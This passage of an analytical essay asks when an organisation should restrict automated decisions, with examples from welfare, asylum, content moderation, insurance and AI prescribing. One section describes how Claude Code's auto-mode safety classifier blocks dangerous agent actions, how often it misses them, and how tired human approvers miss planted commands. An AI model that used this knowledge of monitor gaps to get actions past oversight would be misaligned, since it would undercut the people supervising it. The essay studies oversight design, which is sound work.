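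The number of people affected by the other provisions may be much larger. *AUKUS and AI data centres under scrutiny, estimates continues* (Remeikis, 2026) reproduces an account of a Senate hearing written by the Antipoverty Centre, a welfare advocacy group. An outside analysis had identified 310,000 potentially unlawful cancellations under the reconnection rule. A department official first told senators that the true number was close to that, then suggested that 55% to 70% of those people might have lost their payments anyway because they had found paid work. That would leave 93,000 to 139,500 cancellations in doubt. The percentages came from an unrelated survey, so this range roughly indicates the size of the problem but doesn't establish how many cancellations were unlawful.

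In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan (2026), made the October restart depend on system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. An organisation can also divide a provision by severity, as the department did with the rule on refusing work. According to DEWR's *Payment suspension and cancellation decisions for work refusal failures*, the department resumed suspensions, which it can lift, while cancellations remain paused. But it also resumed cancellations for people who don't reconnect, so severity was not the only test. Duggan expects the remaining provisions to restart in early 2027, with people involved in key parts of the process.

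In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and other welfare groups objected that important questions remained unanswered. By their count, the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was about to resume. At that volume, even a 1% error rate would mean more than 800 wrong cancellations a year.

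### Restricting by a protected trait

Some of the cohorts with the most errors may be groups that discrimination law protects, such as people of one ethnicity or people with a disability. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled, but an average of 16% of the people using the employment service. They were about four and a half times as likely as other users to lose their payments this way. The two percentages cover slightly different periods, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

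Pausing cancellations only for First Nations people would have left out about 520 people, more than half of those affected. The department paused the provision for everyone, which protected both groups from the same legal fault. The pause did not address why First Nations people reached the last stage so much more often, which may have had more to do with earlier decisions.

A restriction based on a protected trait can help or harm the group, depending on which decisions it covers. Requiring human approval for refusals gives customers in the group an extra check before they are refused, but requiring it for payments would make them wait longer for their money. In some countries, treating people differently because of such a trait may be unlawful even when it is meant to protect them. Using a postcode or surname instead could raise the same objection if it mostly picks out the same people.

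The insurer should therefore look for what causes the difference. Suppose 6% of refusals are wrong for customers who write in another language, compared with 1.5% for everyone else, and the cause is poor machine translation. Requiring approval for every refusal that relies on a translated document would cover the decisions the fault could affect, whoever the customer is. If the insurer can't find the cause, it could restrict the rule for everyone, or audit more of the affected group's refusals while it investigates.

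The insurer can do this only if it measures error rates by group, where the law allows, even if it never uses the trait to decide who gets a human check. Partial pooling keeps a small group's estimated error rate close to the average, so without additional audits the insurer would take longer to restrict the refusals that harm that group.

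## When does a restriction do more harm than good?

Restricting an automated system moves its decisions to a fallback, which makes errors of its own, costs money and may keep people waiting. The insurer can learn from an error rate above 2% that its automated refusals are too inaccurate, but not whether claims handlers would do better, or by enough to justify the expense.

### Comparing the system with its fallback

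Restricting a class is worthwhile if the errors it prevents cost more than the added review and delay. For each decision:

net saving = cost of an error × (automated error rate − fallback error rate) − extra cost of review − cost of delay

Suppose 5% of the insurer's automated refusals are wrong, handlers who review the same claims from scratch get 3% wrong, and each review costs $6. Leaving delay aside, human review prevents two errors in every 100 claims. That saves $4 a claim if an error costs $200, which is less than the cost of the review, and $10 a claim if an error costs $500, which is more.

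| Cost of an error | Net saving per claim | Automated error rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$2 | 6.0% |
| $500 | $4 | 4.2% |
| $2,000 | $34 | 3.3% |

A measure of the harm from an error should include what the customer loses. An insurer that counted only what it spends on handling appeals would record almost no harm from most wrong refusals, because most customers never appeal.

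All the break-even rates in the table are above the 2% limit. If 2.5% of automated refusals were wrong, the class would be over its limit, but passing the decisions to handlers with a 3% error rate would make things worse. The insurer would then need to repair the automation or find a better fallback.

For AI agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. If errors don't spread, reviewing either everything or nothing minimizes the total of the two. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, the harm per action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed, and reviewing only some actions can give the lowest total. In the paper's example, the harm per action starts at a third of the review cost, and the agent should act alone in 78% of cases. Errors could spread in a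 similar way at the insurer if one wrong refusal made the system more likely to refuse the customer's next claim.

That formula assumes that review removes all the harm, so it can overstate the value of review. With a 5% error rate and a cost of $200 per error, an unreviewed refusal causes $10 of expected harm, so the formula favors a $6 review even though handlers would prevent only $4 of that harm.

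### Why the expected error rate can be enough

Suppose each error costs $500 and the insurer thinks the automated error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. If it is 2%, human review adds $5 of errors and $6 of expense per claim, a loss of $11. If it is 8%, review prevents $25 of errors for $6, a gain of $19. The average is a gain of $4 per claim, the same as if the insurer knew the rate was 5%. The insurer should therefore restrict the class, although doing so is as likely to lose money as to save it. A rule that required proof of a breach would leave the class unrestricted.

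This follows whenever losses are proportional to errors and switching itself causes no loss, because only the average error rate then affects the expected loss. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. Past data suggest a 70% chance of arriving on time with one and 67% with the other. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician has to board one of them and has no reason to choose the one less likely to arrive on time.

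Their medical example is a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. In a study of 600 patients, the model would spare a net 9 men in 100 a biopsy at a widely accepted risk threshold. This benefit narrowly misses statistical significance, and demonstrating it reliably would take a study four or five times as large. Meanwhile, doctors still have to decide whom to biopsy. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* makes the same argument about choosing between treatments.

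The expected error rate may differ from the rate in the latest sample. If the insurer finds 4 errors in 100 audits but partial pooling with similar classes lowers the estimate to 3%, handlers would do no better than the system.

Uncertainty still affects how much more evidence to collect. If the insurer knew whether the rate was 2% or 8%, it would restrict the class only at 8%, and its average saving would rise from $4 to $9.50 per claim. At 100,000 claims a month, knowing the rate is worth up to $550,000 a month. That would pay for many audits, but it doesn't justify leaving the class unrestricted while they run.

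### When waiting for more certainty pays

Waiting can be better if switching is expensive. Suppose audits will settle within a month whether the error rate is 2% or 8%. Restricting the class now brings an expected gain of $400,000 in that month, but the insurer must first hire and train handlers. If it waits, there is an even chance that it will never need them. Waiting therefore saves half the hiring and training cost on average, so restricting now is better only if the full cost is below $800,000.

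Health agencies weigh the same considerations when they decide whether to approve a treatment during a trial or wait for more results. According to *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, waiting can be better even if the agency could later withdraw approval. This can happen when a treatment has high initial costs and only later health benefits make up for them, because nobody can recover that money if the results disappoint.

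The risk of irreversible harm can justify restricting automated decisions sooner or waiting for stronger evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that reversibility "converts an error into a cost". An insurer can make up for wrongly refusing a dental bill by paying it late, but late payment can't make up for missed urgent treatment, so weaker evidence can justify restricting automated refusals of urgent requests. But if the restriction would leave urgent requests waiting in a queue, the delay could itself cause irreversible harm, and the insurer would need stronger evidence or a faster fallback.

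A restriction can also cut off the evidence that would show it was a mistake. If the insurer pauses the class without running it in shadow mode, it receives no new verdicts on the system's answers, and a false alarm could keep the class paused indefinitely. If it instead demotes the class to human approval, handlers give a verdict on every draft. When the evidence of a problem is equally weak, the insurer therefore has more reason to demote the class than to pause it.

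### Is a false demotion always cheap?

Several frameworks for AI agents make demotion much easier than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, calls for immediate demotion after a critical error or after two consecutive cycles with too many errors. Any team member can trigger it without formal approval. Moving back from full human review to the next tier takes at least five cycles, and the recommended minimum for the highest tier is eight. Weber and Taneja let their system demote an agent automatically but require recorded human authorisation for each promotion.

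This asymmetry guards against giving an agent too much freedom too soon, and it does little harm if the agent produces a few outputs a day that someone would read anyway. It does the insurer much more harm. If the class is sound, with an error rate of 1.5%, human approval costs $600,000 a month in reviews alone. If handlers decide the claims from scratch and get 3% wrong, they also add 1,500 errors a month, which cost another $750,000. With two-week cycles, the five-cycle minimum would keep the restriction in place for ten weeks, at a total cost of about $3.2 million. Slow promotion makes each false demotion more expensive, so a system that restores autonomy slowly should have a higher threshold for removing it.

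*HAIF* also requires demotion if the team has too few people to check the AI's work. This prevents the AI from running without adequate checks, but *HAIF*'s supervised tier requires a full review of every output. Demoting a class because there are too few reviewers can therefore increase their workload, unless the organisation also reduces the number of decisions.

### When reviewers can't keep up

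If the insurer sends 100,000 claims a month to handlers who can review 30,000, the backlog grows by 70,000 a month. After one month, a new claim waits ten weeks for review. After three months, the backlog is 210,000 claims and the wait is seven months.

Delay soon outweighs the benefit of better decisions. If a month's wait costs the average customer $5, a wait of 0.8 months, or about 24 days, cancels the net saving of $4 per claim. The wait reaches that length after only ten days.

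The insurer can instead send handlers only the riskiest claims. Suppose 10% of the riskiest 30,000 refusals are wrong, compared with about 2.9% of the rest. If handlers still get 3% wrong, reviewing the risky ones saves a net $29 each, or $870,000 a month. Reviewing all 100,000 would save only $400,000, even if the insurer had enough handlers. They would be no more accurate than the system on the other 70,000. The insurer should send slightly fewer than 30,000 to allow for busy weeks.

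Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule for choosing which cases to send for human review as the queue changes. Their model covers social media posts, and they cite 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. For each type of post, the system estimates the expected harm of deciding without a person. It sends a post for review only if that harm, suitably weighted, exceeds the delay the post would impose on others, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected harm to qualify for review.

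One study compares each policy with a benchmark that has the same limited review capacity. The worst-case excess loss from using only AI or only people grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in circulation. Under the study's proposed rule, it grows no faster than the square root of that time, so quadrupling the time only doubles the guaranteed limit on the excess loss. The model assumes that a person who reviews a post always learns whether it is harmful, so it leaves out mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers.

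Handlers' mistakes can cancel the benefit of a restriction. If an error costs $500 and a review costs $6, human review of the insurer's refusals no longer saves money once the handlers' error rate rises from 3% to 3.8%. If a team staffed for 30,000 claims had to handle 100,000, they would have less than a third of the usual time for each.

The UK's asylum system, where people made the decisions, shows how hard it is to maintain quality while clearing a backlog. Tuckett (2026) found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the Home Office cut the number of undecided claims by 40% between the end of 2023 and October 2025. Over the last 12 months of that period, only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. Most of the others had serious flaws but probably the right outcome, and assessors scored 6% as failures, mainly because the outcome was probably wrong. Between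 October 2024 and June 2025, about 18% of completed interviews required another one, compared with 2% at the time of a 2021 inspection.

Time pressure was only one cause. The Home Office had quickly recruited more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required, and then shortened their training. The satisfactory share had risen from 45% two years earlier, so quality was poor but not steadily falling as the backlog shrank. The recruitment problem is as relevant to the insurer as the time pressure, because an emergency restriction would probably rely on new or borrowed staff.

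Pressure to clear a backlog can also remove the evidence of how accurate the fallback is. During an earlier effort to clear old asylum claims, the Home Office counted withdrawn claims as decisions. These made up 22% of the total, and according to ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, only one of them underwent formal quality assurance. If handlers stop auditing so they can review more claims, the insurer can no longer tell whether the handlers are more accurate than the system they replaced.

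### Claude Code's return to manual approval

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents act faster than people can check them. Reviewers may trust the output too readily, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve them by reflex. This can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a fallback rule that depends on such approvals. In its auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve each action. If no user is present, it stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the rule as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly attempts something the user wouldn't want.

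False alarms alone should rarely cause the rule to restrict a session. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to reach 20 false blocks. But false blocks may cluster if the agent keeps retrying a harmless action that the classifier wrongly blocks.

Returning to manual approval may make a session less safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a research company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

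People also stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A session with 20 blocks is likely to be long, so the fallback may begin when the user is paying least attention.

The study didn't test the fallback. Three blocks in a row might make a user more careful, whereas the planted command came without warning. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured, and each saw only one planted command.

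Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

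Careful reviewers may do much better than these testers. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected earlier. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The form of the request may also matter, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out individual actions.

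The insurer can test its handlers the same way, by planting refusals it knows to be wrong among the drafts they review. If handlers caught only 13.6% of the errors, the error rate would fall from 5% to 4.3%. At $500 an error, that saves $3.40 a claim, which is less than the $6 each review costs. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample of decisions made automatically within set limits catches more errors than approving every decision. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's study is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test it, because nobody in the study audited a sample.

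### Meta's switched-off systems

Some fallbacks involve no decision at all. If the insurer pauses its refusals and pays every claim, it avoids 5,000 wrong refusals a month, worth $2.5 million at $500 each. But it also pays 95,000 claims that its policies don't cover, which cost $28.5 million at an average of $300 each. If it leaves all the claims unanswered instead, the 5,000 people with valid claims still don't get their money, and they have no decision to appeal.

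Meta estimated that one to two in ten of its content removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large-scale spam. It then audited its automated systems and, in 2025, switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025.

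Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, an increase of two to three views in every 10,000. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more such content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Meta attributed a further rise in violent content to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the rise.

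The figures can't show how much of either change came from switching systems off. Meta also used additional signals to improve other systems, and it required more confidence, and sometimes several layers of review, before removing content. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports. A fall in the number of mistakes also doesn't necessarily mean that removals became more accurate. Removing half as much content at the same error rate would halve the number of mistakes, and Meta did act on less content in many policy areas. Its precision figures, which come from labelled samples, begin only in the third quarter of 2025 and cover the whole world, so they can't be used for a comparison with the period before the audit.

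Later figures for violent content are inconclusive. Meta attributed an increase in the third quarter of 2025 largely to the labelling changes described earlier. The share on Facebook then fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth quarter, which Meta attributed to adjustments in its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, and Meta cited real-world events.

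Even with a clean comparison, someone would have to decide how many wrongful removals are as bad as one more view of a violent post. Meta's experience does show that restricting automated removals can benefit users whose posts stay up while exposing other users to more harmful content.

### When should a person take back control?

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat the choice as one that an organisation makes repeatedly as incidents occur. In their model, a project runs either under a person who uses AI assistance or under an AI agent alone. The person costs more but can check the work. Each incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely, as when a programming agent misreads a test and then edits the wrong file:

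incident rate now = normal rate + fading effects of past incidents

In the model, checking weakens those effects by assumption. A learning algorithm then searches for the policy that best balances project quality against operating costs, risk and a penalty for each switch. The algorithm has data on past incidents but not the true incident rate.

The researchers found some evidence of clustering in records of real agents. They identified errors in 163 programming sessions and examined 9,017 decisions from a separate benchmark. In both datasets, models that used past incidents predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the test portion of the programming data contained only 52 incidents.

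They tested the policies themselves only in simulation. The learned policy scored better than either leaving the AI in control throughout or leaving the person in control throughout. The table shows how much time it gave the person when the project began under AI control:

| Conditions | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% |
| Incidents trigger half as many others | 0.9% |
| Incidents trigger 1.5 times as many others | 73.6% |
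| Human control has a 25% lower fixed cost | 76.0% |
| Human control has a 25% higher fixed cost | 13.7% |

Moderate changes in cost can change whether a restriction does more harm than good, even if the AI's reliability stays the same. A higher switching fee made the policy stay longer in whichever mode it started, so human control became rarer in projects that began with the AI and more common in those that began with a person.

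These percentages depend on costs and incident effects that the researchers chose, so the insurer can't use them as targets. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues note that delays could let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over, which may make sustained supervision more valuable. They add that the best policy would depend on how long the delay lasts compared with an incident's effects.

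This comparison could determine whether a late restriction helps the insurer at all. If the effect of an incident halves every week, only an eighth of it remains when the evidence arrives three weeks later, so a restriction would mostly cover refusals that are no longer at higher risk of error. If the cause is a faulty model version, the errors continue until someone repairs it, and a restriction that starts three weeks late can still prevent all later errors.

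## Who orders a restriction, and how does a class regain its autonomy?

When the evidence favours a restriction, someone still has to impose it. At a 5% error rate, each week spent deciding adds about 700 wrong refusals beyond the number the insurer tolerates. The insurer must later decide when to lift the restriction, often with less evidence, because a restricted system makes fewer decisions to check.

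### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment?

The insurer could decide in advance to require human approval whenever at least 7 of the latest 140 audits find an error. It can calculate how often this rule would restrict a sound class, and nobody can move the threshold after seeing an unwelcome result. But the rule uses only measurements chosen in advance. It may restrict a sound class because reviewers have just become stricter. And if a court declares a common exclusion invalid, the audit count won't change for weeks, although anyone who reads the ruling knows at once that many refusals are now wrong.

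People can take such facts into account, but they may act slowly. Australia's employment department took about ten months from the first legal warning to its first pause. HMRC opened its highest weekly number of enquiries just after it recognised the need to act.

The insurer can let the rule impose the restriction and give a manager a few days to review it. The manager could lift the restriction only by recording new evidence, such as a relabelling exercise that shows reviewers' standards have changed. Nobody would need to wait for the rule before restricting a class on other grounds.

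### Who may act?

An automatic trigger is the fastest option and works at night, but it depends on a steady supply of verdicts. Staff may notice a problem that no measurement covers, and *HAIF* lets any team member demote the system as a routine step. Giving everyone this power is riskier in a large department. If each of 50 claims handlers wrongly demoted the class once every five years, the insurer would have ten false demotions a year. It could instead let any handler put a hold on one kind of refusal, which would end after two days unless a manager confirmed it.

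*HAIF* also requires a named person to be accountable for every AI output, whatever the autonomy level. At higher levels this owner may only check that the monitoring worked. According to the framework, nobody has enough incentive to keep the checks rigorous if responsibility rests with a process. But an owner whose bonus depends on short queues has a reason to delay a demotion and hurry a promotion. The insurer could therefore let the owner restrict the class without anyone else's approval, but require someone outside the department to approve its return to autonomy.

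A regulator can restrict a class against the organisation's wishes, but it is usually the last to learn of errors. If evidence takes three weeks to reach the insurer, and the insurer reports to the regulator monthly, the regulator may hear about a wrong refusal seven weeks after the system issued it.

### Legal duties to suspend

Article 26(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to suspend a system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The Act does not set an error rate that triggers the duty to suspend. "Reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof, so a deployer would find it hard to justify waiting until the confidence interval for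 the error rate lay entirely above its limit for that rate.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, as well as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't expressly mention the refusal of private insurance claims, so the insurer's refusals may fall outside it.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should confirm which timetable is in force before relying on these dates.

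The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about who can act. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must either have access to this "kill functionality" or be able at all times to contact someone who does. The insurer's equivalent would be a way to hold every unsent refusal letter.

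In the United States, a physician or other suitable health professional must review a Medicare Advantage insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it (section 422.566 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Under this federal rule, a system handling these refusals cannot have more autonomy than the human-approval level, however accurate it becomes.

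### Three published sets of rules

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), a more recent proposal than *HAIF*, describes checks on AI agents before they act. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit for discussion as a possible technical standard.

ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured goods, has been in use for decades. A buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if too many items are defective. The standard's switching rules determine when inspection becomes stricter or more lenient. The table lists the switching rules from the 1999 edition.

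| | *HAIF* | Zagarella | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy or stricter inspection | At once after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles over the error limit, or if there are too few people to check the work | One level at once after a single failed check | From normal to tightened when 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail; from reduced to normal when one batch fails or production becomes irregular |
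| More autonomy or more lenient inspection | After at least 3, 5 or 8 cycles, depending on the level, with errors below the limit, no critical errors and enough people for the new checks | One level after the pass rate stays above an upper threshold for a set number of cycles | From tightened to normal after 5 consecutive batches pass; from normal to reduced after at least 10 to 15 good batches, if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
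| Stop | No separate rule | No separate rule | When 5 batches in total have failed under tightened inspection; it resumes, still tightened, once the supplier has improved quality |

The ISO rules are the best understood of the three. Because the inspector samples at random, anyone can calculate how often a good or bad supplier will trigger each switch. But the rules are designed for cases where the result for one batch is known before the next few arrive, and the insurer's verdicts are three weeks old.

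Neither AI proposal has a published trial. *HAIF* illustrates its rules with an invented software team and leaves field studies to future work. Zagarella's draft reports no test. Lamaakal and colleagues didn't test these switching rules in their experiments either.

### How often a single failure demotes a sound class

Suppose the insurer counts each audited refusal as a check and demotes the class after one failure. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 checks is:

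1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

At 20 verdicts a day, a class exactly at its limit would run for two and a half days on average before its first failure. A class with a 5% error rate would run for one day, so the rule barely distinguishes between them. A class would need an error rate of about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 refusals, to keep its chance of demotion in 100 checks below 5%.

Zagarella justifies fast demotion by arguing that a missed safety problem is usually much worse than a temporary increase in checking. This can be true for an agent that takes a few risky actions, but the insurer tolerates 2,000 wrong refusals a month. The draft's rules also conflict. One demotes an agent after any failed check, while another keeps its level unchanged if the pass rate stays between two thresholds. After 99 passes and one failure, the first rule would demote the agent, but the second might not.

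*HAIF*'s critical-error rule has a similar problem at this volume. If one wrong refusal in a hundred concerned urgent treatment and the insurer counted those as critical, a class exactly at its limit would make 20 critical errors a month, and the first one discovered would trigger its demotion. The two-cycle rule is less sensitive. With two-week cycles and 280 audits in each, a class with a true error rate of 1.5% has about a 25% chance of appearing to exceed 2% in any one cycle, and about a 6% chance in two given consecutive cycles. The rule would still falsely demote it about every 41 weeks on average.

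The ISO standard also lets a single failure trigger a switch, but only from its most lenient level, and the failure is a whole batch and not one defective item. If the insurer treats a week's 140 audits as a batch, and the batch fails when at least 7 refusals are wrong, it can compare two versions of the rule:

| Demote the class when | Average time to demotion at a 2% error rate | Average time at a 5% error rate, after verdicts begin to arrive |
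|---|---|---|
| One week fails | 10 months | 1.8 weeks |
| Two of five weeks fail | 10 years | 3.7 weeks |

Waiting for a second failed week makes false demotions about twelve times rarer. It also delays detection of a bad class by about 13 days, during which the system issues another 1,300 wrong refusals beyond the tolerated number. The two-in-five rule therefore suits refusals that the insurer can easily correct, while refusals of urgent treatment may justify acting after the first failed week.

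### Hysteresis and holding times

If the insurer uses the same threshold to demote and restore a class, chance alone can move the class back and forth. Hysteresis means setting separate thresholds for demoting and restoring, with a gap between them in which the class's status stays the same.

Suppose the true error rate is 2% and the insurer judges the class each month on 600 audits. If it demotes the class whenever the observed rate exceeds 2% and restores it otherwise, the level changes about once every two months. If it demotes the class above 3% and restores it only below 1.5%, the level changes about once every 17 months. But problems last longer when the error rate is between the two thresholds. A class with a true error rate of 2.5% would run for five to six months, on average, before the insurer demoted it.

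A minimum holding time prevents the insurer from restoring a class before the relevant evidence exists. Suppose the insurer demotes the class, repairs the system the same day and leaves handlers to approve the new drafts. If it relies on its usual audits, the first verdict on a draft made after the repair arrives on day 21. Even if every verdict is clean, the insurer needs about 150 of them to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 2%, which takes until day 28. If it restored the class after two weeks, all of its verdicts would be on drafts from the old version. If the repair had failed, the insurer would not find out for three more weeks, and in that time the system would make another 2,100 wrong refusals beyond the tolerated number.

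The holding time and each stage of a gradual return should therefore cover the evidence lag and the time needed to collect enough verdicts. If the insurer automated 1% of refusals in the first week, 10% in the second and all of them in the third, it would reach full volume on day 14, a week before the first verdict on the initial 1%. Reviewers can shorten the wait by checking new answers immediately instead of adding them to the normal queue.

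*HAIF* counts its waiting periods in work cycles, and Zagarella recommends setting them according to how serious an error would be. Neither links these periods to the evidence lag. Zagarella warns that an overly long period makes recovery from a false alarm disproportionately slow.

### How a restricted class can earn new evidence

A paused class issues no refusals, so customers have nothing to appeal and auditors have nothing new to sample. The insurer has to collect new evidence on purpose, and each method can establish different things:

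| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How often the system would be wrong on current claims | How customers respond, and whether the refusal process works |
| Full review before sending | How often a reviewer disagrees, while the reviewer can still correct errors | Mistakes that the reviewer shares or can't see in the file |
| Small random release | Error and appeal rates in real use, compared with the fallback | Rare failures and problems that appear only at high volume |
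| Capped volume | That the system can run without exceeding a set amount of harm | The error rate for other claims, unless the insurer selects the capped ones at random |

In shadow mode, the system answers live claims, but handlers make the decisions. The system therefore puts no customer at risk, but a disagreement with a handler doesn't prove that the system was wrong. Suppose it would refuse 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and handlers independently misjudge 3% of the same claims. They would disagree with the system on about 49 claims, or 4.9%, more than twice its true error rate. Occasionally, both would make the same mistake, which comparing their answers would miss. The insurer therefore needs to carefully review a random sample of the system's answers, including those the handlers agreed with.

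Shadow mode also produces no appeals against the system, because when a handler pays a claim, the customer never learns that the system would have refused it. An error in the refusal letter, such as a wrong appeal deadline, would stay hidden too.

Reviewing every decision before it is sent exposes customers to little extra risk, provided reviewers catch the errors. But the study of Claude Code's users found that people who approve one proposal after another may miss most of the bad ones. For part of the sample, the insurer can hide the system's answer until the reviewer has decided the claim.

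In a small random release, the insurer might let the system decide 1% of its usual monthly refusals, or 1,000, without prior approval. If 5% were wrong, 50 customers would be affected instead of 5,000. If reviewers later checked all 1,000 and found 20 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. Random selection matters because if staff chose easy claims, the error rate would be lower than for the rest.

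A cap limits the damage, but results under a cap prove little by themselves. At 500 refusals a day, a 5% error rate would produce 525 wrong refusals during the three-week lag, compared with 3,500 at full volume. But if the system takes the first 500 claims each day, most may be electronic claims filed overnight, which may not be typical of the rest. HMRC capped its restart at 50 new enquiries a week, while Australia's employment department brought back one kind of decision at a time.

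Using these methods, the insurer could restore the class in four stages:

1. Run the system in shadow mode until reviewers have checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers. Continue only if at most 12 are wrong, which puts the upper bound on the error rate just below 2%.
2. Release a random 1% of refusals, check all of them and wait at least one evidence lag.
3. Release a random 10% with regular audits, and wait again.
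4. Return to full volume but keep the audits and the rule for demotion.

At the first stage, a system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 79% chance of passing, compared with 27% at a rate of 1.5% and 4% at 2%. With a smaller test of 240 answers and at most one error, the 1% system would pass only 31% of the time. A larger test is therefore less likely to keep a good system restricted, and it can easily pay for itself. If a careful review costs $60, ten times as much as an ordinary one, 1,000 reviews cost $60,000, while human approval of every refusal costs $600,000 a month.

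### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has tried a staged release of automated prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of certain state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old prescription label and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The system either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances.

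By October, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported, the state's pilots also included Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI. Legion renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla issues first prescriptions for acne. Three of the pilots relax doctors' checks in stages:

| Pilot | Doctor approves before sending | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
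| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Legion's figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's from Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

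Doctronic's agreement with Utah applies the first stage of doctors' reviews to the first 250 patients overall. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. Fortune (2026) instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also gives 250 requests for each group. The office can amend the terms in writing, so the reviews in practice could be stricter.

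If doctors find no errors in the first stage's 250 reviews, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the overall rate of wrong renewals. But the list of medicines covers at least nine classes, from contraceptives to blood thinners. If 5% of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, doctors would review only about 13 blood thinner renewals. Even if all 13 were sound, the error rate for that class could be as high as 21%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each of nine classes would take 2,250 reviews, but would give the 1.2% bound for every class in which doctors found no errors.

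The agreement's benchmarks include how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no figure for moving to the next stage. Legion must achieve more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. A system with a true agreement rate of 98% would have about a 44% chance of passing Legion's first stage and less than a 1% chance of passing the second. The second stage is the harder test, but in that stage a doctor checks each prescription only after the pharmacy has received it.

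#### The call for suspension

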